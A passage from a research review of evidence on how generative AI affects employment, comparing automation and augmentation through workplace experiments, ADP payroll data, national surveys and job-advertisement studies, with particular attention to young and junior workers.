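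### Consultants who chose their own mode

In these trials, the company decided what the AI would do. In a study at Boston Consulting Group, researchers gave 244 junior consultants the same platform, built on GPT-4, and let them decide how and how much to use it. The task, Walsh writes in *3 ways to use AI*, was to advise a fictional chief executive on which of three brands to invest in, using interview notes and business data. The researchers recorded every exchange with the AI.

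The consultants used the AI in three ways. "Centaurs", 14% of the consultants, did the analysis themselves and asked the AI for specific help. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. "Cyborgs", 60%, worked with the AI throughout, checking and disputing its suggestions but often letting it lead. "Self-automators", 27%, pasted in the data and used what the AI produced. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, adds that 44% of the self-automators didn't change a word of the result.

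| Style | Share | Recommendation | Persuasiveness | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | Most accurate | High | More about business analysis |
| Cyborg | 60% | Less accurate | High | How to work with AI |
| Self-automator | 27% | Less accurate | Lower | Neither |

Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, draws a conclusion close to Xu and colleagues' claim: "We can no longer look just at 'Do people use AI?'" The data don't fully support this conclusion. The consultants chose their own style, and those who already knew how to analyse a market may have felt more able to limit their use of the AI. Centaurs might then have been the most accurate whatever tool they had. There were also only about 34 centaurs, and the evidence on learning comes from follow-up interviews, in which people describe what they think they learned.

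The study shows that access to a tool doesn't determine whether people use it to automate or augment their work. The participants had the same employer, task and software and knew that researchers were watching, yet more than a quarter of them automated work central to their job.

### Learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a software library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using the library. Half, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI to measure what they had learned.

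The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, or two grade points, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check what an AI has written. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think those developers learned by fixing them.

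The AI group was not significantly faster either. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes thinking about and typing their questions. In a pilot study, the AI group had been much faster because the others kept having trouble with ordinary Python. That advantage disappeared in the main trial, where everyone got hints on Python syntax.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

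| Pattern | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

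The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three about 69%. These scores imply that the AI group averaged about 50% and the group without AI about two thirds. The people who stayed engaged therefore learned roughly as much as those without AI, but no more, at least in this hour.

The patterns don't match the split between automation and augmentation neatly. Two people had the AI write the code, which is automation, then asked it questions until they understood what it had done. They scored highest, though their method looked almost the same as that of the people who scored 39%. If this holds in larger groups, how much beginners learn depends on what they do with the AI's work, which a firm's deployment decision only partly determines. A firm that has the AI write code and pays juniors to explain it may train them better than one that gives them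 an assistant and a tight deadline.

The groups are tiny, though, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so a keen learner would both ask for explanations and do well on a quiz. Shen and Tamkin randomized only whether people could use an AI chat tool, and they told participants to finish as fast as they could. They did the work at or with Anthropic, and they expect agents that need no conversation to harm learning more than the chat assistant did.

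The support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study seem to have learned from their AI assistant. When it went down temporarily, they remained more productive than before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions most closely. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tools give people different kinds of practice. A suggested reply shows a beginner what a good colleague would write, hundreds of times over several months, and a beginner can pick up a phrase by using it. But using a program someone else wrote doesn't teach a person to find its mistakes.

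AI may also erode skills that workers already have, but the evidence for this comes mostly from medicine, and from AI that reads images instead of generating text. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of examinations without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study included only 19 doctors, and that other measures of their performance did not fall significantly. The study was also observational, so it justifies more research into skill loss but is weak evidence that skill loss has happened.

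The best workers' skill may also erode in another way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noticed that top performers followed the assistant's suggestions more and more closely, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. The assistant had learned from people like them, so if they stop writing their own replies, later versions will have less to learn from. This would be a second supply problem, in addition to the one in the training-pipeline models.

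### Assigning the way of working

Randomly assigning people to working styles would remove the concern that different kinds of people choose different styles. Chen and Chan did something close to this in an advertising experiment that Jabarian and Henkel cite. People designed advertisements with different kinds of help from AI, and the results got better or worse depending on the kind of help.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a trial at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. that gave all 388 participating employees the same tool, Microsoft Copilot, and varied only how they used it. In the first task, some pairs of employees followed a set procedure that required them to use the AI together, while others worked however they liked. In the second, individuals received either ordinary training in Copilot's features or training that presented the AI as a "thought partner". The outcomes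 include the quality of their documents, which a language model graded. Each pair got both the procedure and the "thought partner" training, or neither, so differences on the second task could partly reflect what people had just done in the first. All the employees were using AI to augment their work, so the trial compares two kinds of augmentation.

*Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, which Harvard Business School researchers registered for February 2026, is closer to the choice firms now face. It compares agents that staff build from local knowledge, an agent the company develops centrally, and standard Copilot. It measures quality and productivity, so even if one option clearly did best, the results would not show how many people a firm would want working with each kind of agent.

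Two experiments on teams bear on that question more directly. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product ideas with or without AI, and either alone or with a colleague. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned more than 2,200 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. Those working with an agent produced about 50% more advertisements per worker, so one person with an agent made about three quarters as many as two people working together.

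Both experiments look like augmentation to the worker who remains but like automation to the colleague the AI replaces. A firm could therefore cite them as easily to support cutting staff as to support helping them.

### What the trials hold fixed

Each of these experiments fixes the number of people at work and measures what they produce. Whether a 15% gain eliminates jobs depends on demand, which none of the experiments measured. Demand for customer support may not rise much when support gets cheaper, because customers won't have more late parcels to ask about. The outlook for software jobs is more hopeful, since cheaper programs may attract many new buyers.

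Alibaba pays its support workers by the chat, and during the automation trial it also kept pay fixed, so they earned the same for a standardised chat whether they or the AI handled it. A company has little reason to keep paying people for chats that a machine finishes, so the trial may be a poor guide to how workers fare once those terms change. Alibaba also gave both systems to all its workers the day after each trial ended, so no comparison group remained by the time the company could have adjusted its hiring.

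The one trial that measured hiring, Jabarian and Henkel's study, can't show how many jobs there were. Recruiters judged whether each applicant was good enough, and AI interviews increased the number who passed. But if the client companies needed a fixed number of workers, some people who received the extra offers may have taken places that would otherwise have gone to other applicants, perhaps in the comparison group. Beginners as a whole would then have gained less than 12%, and possibly nothing.

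Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The AI assistant they studied made novices much more productive, and they note that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by building systems that replace them. Their data came from one company and its contractors, and didn't include wages or whom the company hired next.

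## Payroll and employment records

Payroll records, unlike the experiments, can show whom firms hire and keep once AI is available. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, which serves firms that employ more than 26 million people. The paper follows employment by age and occupation from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until June 2026. The three economists suspect that young workers in occupations exposed to AI are an early warning, like the canaries miners once took underground to detect gas.

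### The ADP sample

The main sample contains only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021, and it covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three economists work, counts 25,000 firms in a similar sample. The ADP sample's main advantage is its size. It has at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 alone, while the Current Population Survey, the official monthly household survey, covers about 50,000 employed people of all ages.

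Compared with the whole economy, the sample has more manufacturers, fewer shops and restaurants, hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees, and a larger share of workers in exposed occupations. It also includes only firms that stayed in the records, which favours successful ones. Employment at these firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as national payrolls. Among all ADP firms, including those that joined or left, it fell by 3.7%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find similar differences between exposed and less exposed occupations in both samples.

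They rank occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divide them into five groups. The least exposed group includes warehouse labourers, cleaners and home health aides. The most exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and software developers.

### The gap among young workers

Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% over the period, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so the records show no mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure of 19% comes from comparing these two sets of occupations. If each had started with 1,000 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 890, which is 19% fewer than the 1,100 in the other. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed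 occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The numbers of young software developers and customer service representatives have fallen while those of their older colleagues have grown, and among home health aides the youngest group has grown fastest. The result also holds with five other exposure measures, which show employment of young workers in the most exposed group falling by 10% to 13%.

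Since November 2022, employment in the most exposed group of occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year for women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5% a year for men of the same age, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Young women have also done worse than young men in the least exposed occupations, so the Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the jobs women hold. About 65% of the women in its sample work in the two most exposed groups, compared with about 51% of the men.

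The decline came from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a person appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when a person disappears from it. Both have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, so layoffs don't explain the gap between them. Hiring fell more in the exposed occupations.

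The effect is so clear in one narrow age group partly because workers soon age out of it. A worker hired at 23 leaves the group at 26, so the group shrinks quickly when hiring slows, while older groups keep the people they have. A general hiring slump could therefore look like an AI effect, especially in exposed occupations, which more often recruit graduates in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap is similar in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. The records still can't show whether junior jobs have been cut permanently or whether this is the temporary hiring freeze that Friebel and colleagues expect when AI only makes staff more productive.

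Pay has hardly responded. The starting pay of young recruits shows no obvious relation to exposure, whereas in Xu and colleagues' model a firm that automates juniors' tasks hires fewer juniors, expects more of them and pays them more. The pay data are only weak evidence against a higher entry requirement, because they exclude bonuses and shares, employers adjust pay slowly, and payroll records don't show what new recruits know.

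### Comparing workers within the same firm

Young people in exposed occupations may simply work for firms that had a bad few years. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a model that they apply to each age group separately:

log(expected employment) = α(firm, exposure group) + β(firm, month) + γ(exposure group, month)

The first term allows for each firm's usual mix of occupations. The second accounts for anything that changes the firm's employment of that age group as a whole in a given month, such as a rise in its borrowing costs. The third, the result of interest, is the change in employment in exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones. Suppose a bank employs young programmers and young security guards. If both groups shrink by the same proportion, β accounts for the decline and γ stays at zero. If only the number of programmers falls, γ becomes negative.

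This within-firm estimate was the headline result in 2025, but the August 2026 revision replaced it with the simpler comparison between occupations.

| Version | Data to | Headline gap | Within-firm estimate, most exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | −11.7 log points |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | −15 log points |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | −6.8 log points |

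The headline column therefore mixes two measures. By the simple comparison used in 2026, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened to 19%. The 16% also looks overstated. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) report a fall of 15 log points, or about 14%. The 16% seems to be how far the least exposed group had moved ahead.

The within-firm estimate shrank mainly because the researchers improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations from workers' own records. The −6.8 figure also uses looser rules about which firms to include. Under the original rules, the estimate for the most exposed group is −5.3 log points, and chance could easily produce a result that size. The estimate for the second most exposed group grew in size, from −10.5 log points in the first version to −12.8.

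Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices, but it drops the control that ruled out the most obvious rival explanations. Without controls, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers is 18 to 19 percentage points, and within firms it is about 7. Much of the gap therefore seems to be between firms, with exposed young people tending to work for employers that held back on hiring young workers in every occupation. AI could be the reason if firms that deploy it become cautious about hiring in general, but there are many other possible reasons. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and say that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

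*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 under the within-firm model, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later start is more consistent with AI as a cause in one respect, since few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

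### The test of mode

To see whether the type of AI use matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine the payroll records with the Anthropic Economic Index. They rank occupations separately by the index's automation and augmentation ratios, then follow the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the resulting groups.

Occupations with the highest automation ratios have lost young workers. Growth does not consistently rise or fall with the augmentation ratio, though the group of occupations with the highest augmentation ratios is among the fastest growing. In the paper's summary, employment is "flat or rising" where AI complements workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results monthly on a public dashboard, was more cautious in October 2026, reporting a noticeable relationship for the automation ratio and no clear one for the augmentation ratio.

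The two descriptions are compatible, but the dashboard's is more accurate for beginners. Young people's jobs have declined where people delegate more to AI, but haven't reliably grown where people collaborate with it more. This is close to Xu and colleagues' model, in which augmentation leaves the number of juniors unchanged. It doesn't support the hope that augmentation creates entry-level jobs.

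Some of the contrast also comes from how the rankings work, because the automation ranking partly measures how much people use AI. The average occupation in that ranking's lowest group accounts for 0.05% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.73% in the highest group. In the augmentation ranking, the average occupation in the bottom two groups has hardly any use, and use doesn't rise steadily across the other three. Occupations with high automation ratios may therefore have lost young workers because people in them use AI more, whether to automate or augment. The results barely change when Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop occupations with little Claude use, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

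The better test is a regression that includes both ratios and the amount of Claude use, which is an occupation's share of Claude conversations relative to the number of people who work in it. For each measure, the table shows the difference in employment change between November 2022 and June 2026, in percentage points, associated with being one standard deviation higher on that measure, holding the other two fixed. Standard errors are in parentheses, and an estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

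| Age and usage data | Automation ratio | Augmentation ratio | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25, first index release | −9.8 (1.8) | +1.6 (2.1) | −2.9 (1.8) |
| 22–25, later releases | −8.4 (1.4) | −1.0 (1.9) | −2.3 (1.6) |
| 26–30, first release | −3.6 (1.3) | +1.0 (1.9) | 0.0 (1.8) |
| 41–49, first release | −0.8 (1.0) | +2.4 (1.0) | −2.0 (2.5) |
| 50 and over, first release | −0.6 (0.9) | +1.5 (0.8) | −3.7 (1.6) |

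Of the automation ratio, the augmentation ratio and the amount of use, only the automation ratio has a clear effect on employment among the youngest workers. Its effect is more than three times as large as that of the amount of use, and it fades with age. Augmentation is associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40, so if it has created any jobs, they have gone to experienced people.

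This regression comes closest in this literature to testing the claim that mode matters more than adoption, and its result supports the claim. However, it leaves out the exposure score, so it can't show whether the automation ratio predicts anything that exposure doesn't. It also leaves out education, the control that weakens the paper's main result most. Occupations in which people hand complete tasks to Claude may be those whose work is easiest to specify and check, and young workers there might have lost jobs under either mode.

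The amount of use is also a poor stand-in for the adoption rate, because it covers only Claude and includes many conversations that are not for work. Measurement error tends to pull a variable's estimated effect towards zero, so the regression may understate how much adoption matters. The automation ratio is also measured with error, which makes its strong estimated effect more striking, though part of that effect may be due to a badly measured variable in the same regression.

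The usage data also begin in late 2024, when young people's employment in exposed occupations was already falling. Firms that had stopped hiring juniors for some other reason might well have begun to delegate routine work to Claude, in which case the automation ratio would be a result of the hiring cut rather than its cause.

The most automated occupations in the first index release include accountants, receptionists and business operations specialists, all of them standard entry-level office jobs. The most augmented include chief executives, registered nurses, and maintenance and repair workers. Few people aged 22 to 25 are chief executives, and nurses and repair workers do much of their work by hand. Comparing these groups therefore provides little evidence about what would happen to an accounting firm's trainees if the firm switched from automation to augmentation.

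The labels also change between releases. Supervisors of office staff are among the examples of the most automated occupations in the first release and of the most augmented in the later ones, which also include requests from companies' own software. The main result still holds with the later labels.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare US states by Claude use relative to the size of the labour force. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most use and by least in the states with the least. In Anthropic's data on countries, automation makes up a smaller share of use in places with more use per person. If that is also true of US states, young people's employment fell most where automation's share was smallest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the mode of use matters more than the adoption rate. But the states with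 the most use probably also have many technology firms, whose hiring slowed for other reasons.

If these results are causal and augmentation has no effect on junior employment, the formula from the beginning of the report gives an average change in junior employment of A × m × a, where A is the share of firms that adopt AI, m is the share of adopters that automate, and a is the effect of automation. If 40% of firms adopt AI, half of them automate, and automation reduces junior employment by 10%, the average fall is 2%. Doubling adoption would increase the fall to 4%, as would having every adopter automate. But if every adopter switched to augmentation, the loss would disappear without any firm giving up AI.

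Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the age pattern may arise because AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles on both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result holds after controlling for education, so the first may only reflect weak employment growth in graduate jobs.

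### Education, earlier trends and interest rates

Young people in exposed occupations differ from their peers in many ways besides exposure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the most likely rival explanations. The next table shows the gap in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed groups at ages 22 to 25 as they make these adjustments.

| Adjustment | Firms in the records since 2018 | Firms in the records since 2021 |
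|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more and leaves it hard to distinguish from chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that AI may act through education, since it is best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect of AI. They treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range.

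Differences in education make it harder to tell how AI has affected knowledge work. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has declined overall, and the size of the decline depends little on exposure to AI. The clear difference by exposure appears in occupations where at most 30% have degrees, such as many clerical and service jobs. AI may have affected nearly all graduate work, or young graduates may have been held back by something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because in none of the least exposed occupations are more than 35% of workers graduates.

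A second difficulty is that exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Relative to the least exposed group, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to its peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022 it had returned to its 2018–2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the boom and see the remaining 17 as new. If employment were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, but it has continued for more than three years since.

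Frank, Sabet and colleagues dispute this reading in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). They find that the decline began before ChatGPT whether they score occupations by automation or by augmentation. This challenges the result on automation versus augmentation more directly than it challenges the overall gap. If occupations with high automation ratios were already declining before firms could deploy ChatGPT, the ratio may reflect which occupations were vulnerable rather than which uses of AI are harmful.

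In the ADP records used in the November 2025 version of *Canaries*, employment in occupations that rank highest on the Claude-based measures, including the automation ratio, grew about as fast as in other occupations from 2018 until generative AI arrived, then diverged. When occupations are ranked by exposure score instead, employment in the most exposed group had already begun to grow more slowly around 2020. This comparison covers only firms that stayed with ADP throughout.

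Interest rates appear to explain little of the gap, although the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and adjusting for that sensitivity barely changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. The sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms and banks. However, leaving out computer occupations changes the estimate by less than half a percentage point, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it from −19.3 to −16.6.

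Remote work could also reduce junior hiring, if managers are reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work, not AI, explains the falling share of junior hires in exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP records, they found that AI exposure predicted the decline and remote work added nothing to it. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job advertisements and define juniors by role instead of age. One weakness of the ADP analysis is that it measures change from 2019, which may have been an unusually good year for juniors in exposed jobs. Its estimate for 2018 is about as negative as the one for 2022.

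### National surveys

The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, can be used to check whether the ADP result holds nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group in the survey, and 13.2 points less in the ADP sample. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a small advantage for exposed workers, which rules out a national gap as large as ADP's over those years if the survey's figures are sound.

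The gap in the survey is somewhat uncertain because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration before it published the 2024 data, which affects the weights that turn survey answers into national totals. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues count respondents without these weights, the gap rises to 4.7 points, still much smaller than in the ADP sample.

The disagreement varies by sector. For two broad sectors, the table shows employment growth in the most exposed group minus growth in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024.

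| Workers aged 22 to 25 | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

In professional, information and financial services, where much knowledge work takes place, the survey and the payroll records agree closely, which is good evidence that the decline there is real. Hospitals, schools and public bodies seem to have seen growth instead, with young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rising by about 13% in the survey. The survey weights exaggerate the gap between exposed workers and others in this sector, but exposed workers are still 11 points ahead when respondents are counted without weights.

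These employers matter a good deal for who gets knowledge work. A young accountant who can't find a job at a consultancy may find one at a hospital, but the consultancy's payroll would show only the lost job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that jobs may have moved to employers outside their sample, including new and very small firms. If so, the ADP gap overstates how many young people have lost access to knowledge work, though it may still describe how the work has shifted between employers. The survey data stop in 2024, and the ADP gap has widened considerably since.

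### Denmark and the studies that find no effect

Evidence from other countries is mixed. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, researchers have found similar falls in hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2022. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found the same pattern by age in Denmark but no relation between the changes at individual firms and whether those firms encourage their staff to use AI.

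If AI causes the pattern, it should be stronger at firms that adopt the technology. The Danish result suggests that occupations with high exposure scores may be struggling for other reasons. AI may also harm workers at firms that don't use it, as in Ide and Talamàs's model, where autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable workers at those firms.

The Danish study's result is less of a problem for the claim that the effect on jobs depends on whether AI automates or augments work. Employers that encourage staff to use chatbots are mostly augmenting them, so under that claim those workers' jobs should be fairly safe. An employer that uses software to answer customers may never encourage its staff to use AI. The study tests only the first kind of adoption, which is probably the kind least likely to cut junior jobs.

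In the United States, the Budget Lab at Yale finds little relation between exposure to AI and changes in total employment in the Current Population Survey. A follow-up study that allows for other differences between occupations reaches the same conclusion. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also find no aggregate effect. Using data to 2024, Johnston and Makridis find that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI.

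Other researchers find signs of harm. Tucker, in a Census Bureau working paper, finds that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of these trends may have begun earlier. Hyman and colleagues find some evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed, college-educated workers in California. In the ADP data, by contrast, hiring fell but separations did not rise.

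Most of the null results concern total employment, where the decline in the ADP data would be hard to detect. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, so the affected workers are about 4.2% of the total. A gap of 21 points among them lowers total employment by about 0.9%. The two most exposed groups make up about two thirds of the sample, so the loss across workers of all ages in those groups is about 1.3% in three and a half years. A survey of 50,000 workers could easily miss a change of that size. Its estimates for young workers would also be imprecise, since it reaches perhaps 3,500 employed people of that age a month, divided among five levels of exposure.

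The null results rule out some stronger claims. If firms had replaced experienced staff in exposed occupations as fast as young workers' numbers have fallen, the losses would equal several per cent of all employment, and both the surveys and the ADP records would show them. The null results are much weaker evidence about beginners' access to jobs. They are almost no evidence about whether automation and augmentation have different effects, because total employment by exposure combines firms that automate with firms that augment.

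Researchers can't separate those firms in the ADP records either, because ADP anonymizes its clients before sharing the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which employers adopted AI, so they have to infer whether it automates or augments work from what Claude's users do in each occupation.

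## Job advertisements and hiring by adopting firms

Researchers can learn more about employers from job advertisements than from payroll records. Advertisements describe the work and list the skills the employer wants, and many can be matched to the firm that posted them. But an advertisement records a plan that the firm may never carry out, and employers can reword one without changing the job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) finds that the number of US advertisements peaked around the second quarter of 2022 and fell throughout 2023. ChatGPT therefore arrived during a general hiring slump, which makes its effect on advertisements harder to isolate.

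### Occupations prone to automation or augmentation

In *Displacement or Complementarity?*, Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025) try to separate automation from augmentation. They conclude that generative AI reduces demand and skill requirements in jobs built on structured cognitive tasks, and raises both in jobs where people work with AI. The method and figures appear in *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE).

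The three researchers used advertisements from 2019 to March 2025, covering nearly all US vacancies. They had ChatGPT assess how far generative AI could automate more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations. Occupations with many structured, repetitive tasks that AI could do were rated as prone to automation. The researchers also gave each occupation an augmentation score based on its mix of tasks that AI could and couldn't do. Microbiologists, financial analysts and clinical neuropsychologists score highly because their work combines both kinds of task.

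After ChatGPT's launch, job advertisements fell by 13% in automation-prone occupations and rose by 20% in augmentation-prone ones. The article gives no comparison group, but these changes are probably relative to other occupations, since an absolute increase of 20% would be surprising while total advertisements were mostly falling.

Both labels depend only on judgements of whether AI could do a task. If ChatGPT judges that AI could do nine of a support job's ten tasks, the job looks prone to automation, and if AI could do five, it looks prone to augmentation. Neither label changes if the employer stops using AI to draft replies and has it answer customers instead. Srinivasan and co-authors warn that how companies integrate AI decides whether jobs disappear or grow, but their labels don't record what any company did.

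The fall in advertisements may have other causes. It was largest in finance and technology, which are sensitive to interest rates, and Iscenko and Millet find that advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release. Economists at the Dallas Fed partly control for these causes by comparing occupations within the same industry in Texas. By early 2025, firms there posted about 8% fewer advertisements for the more automatable occupations, relative to the others. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues find no statistically significant effect of generative AI on advertisements or layoffs.

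### Fewer skills and a higher entry requirement

The skills in the advertisements seem to contradict Xu and colleagues' model of the firm.

| | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs in the model | Fewer | Unchanged |
| Entry requirement in the model | Higher | Lower |
| Number of advertisements | −13% | +20% |
| Skills listed in advertisements | 7% fewer | More, including AI skills |

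The last row doesn't measure the entry requirement, however. In the model, that requirement is the difficulty of the problems a junior must be able to solve, while a count of skills reflects how many kinds of work an employer mentions. In the worked example, automation raises the requirement from 0.406 to 0.540, but the AI now attempts every problem up to a difficulty of 0.4. Apart from redoing the AI's mistakes, juniors solve only the problems between 0.4 and 0.540 by themselves, a range about a third as wide as before. An employer advertising that work would therefore list fewer skills while hiring people who know a third more.

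Augmentation has the reverse effect in the example. Juniors with an AI assistant work on problems up to a difficulty of 0.615, though the firm requires them to know less than before. An employer could therefore advertise a job with a longer list of skills even though the job is easier to get.

This shows only that the model and the advertisements could both be right. Jobs in automation-prone occupations may really have become simpler, as inventory clerks' work did when computers took over the pricing. Zakerinia and colleagues interpret their result this way. The additional AI skills may also keep out beginners who have never used the tools. The advertisements cover experienced staff as well as juniors, so a change in the average could come from either group. The years of experience required would be a better guide to the entry requirement than the number of skills.

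### Advertisements for beginners

Freelance platforms have something close to that measure, because clients can state how much experience they want. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, studied more than three million advertisements posted on a large international platform between January 2021 and September 2023. They grouped the advertisements by required skills into 116 clusters, had GPT-4o label each cluster as substitutable by AI, complementary to it or unaffected, and changed the labels they disagreed with. The final labels were 12 substitutable clusters, 59 complementary and 45 unaffected.

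After ChatGPT's launch, advertisements in the substitutable clusters fell by 7% while those in the unaffected clusters grew, a 25% decline relative to the unaffected work. Demand for writers of "About Us" pages fell by 59%, and demand for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. The losses were concentrated in jobs of up to three weeks. Complementary clusters as a group showed no clear change, though demand for people who build AI chatbots nearly tripled. An earlier study of 1.4 million freelance advertisements, summarised in The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, found a similar 21% fall in automation-prone work compared with manual work.

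The results so far fit the claim that the way AI is deployed matters, but those for beginners fit less well. In Xu and colleagues' model, automation shuts beginners out and augmentation lets them in. Yet in the complementary clusters, clients posted fewer novice jobs, for which they say they will hire an inexperienced person cheaply. In the substitutable clusters, the decline in postings differed little by level of experience.

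One explanation is that freelancers aren't part of the client's staff. If ChatGPT lets the staff do what a novice freelancer used to do, it augments the staff and replaces the freelancer. Teutloff and colleagues suggest something similar. AI can also augment and replace the same freelancer. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 13 used generative AI in their work and also said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days, and that "now AI can create it in at most 15 minutes".

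The platform data end in September 2023, and the clusters labeled complementary include much programming work. AI agents have since taken on far more of that work, so the label may be out of date.

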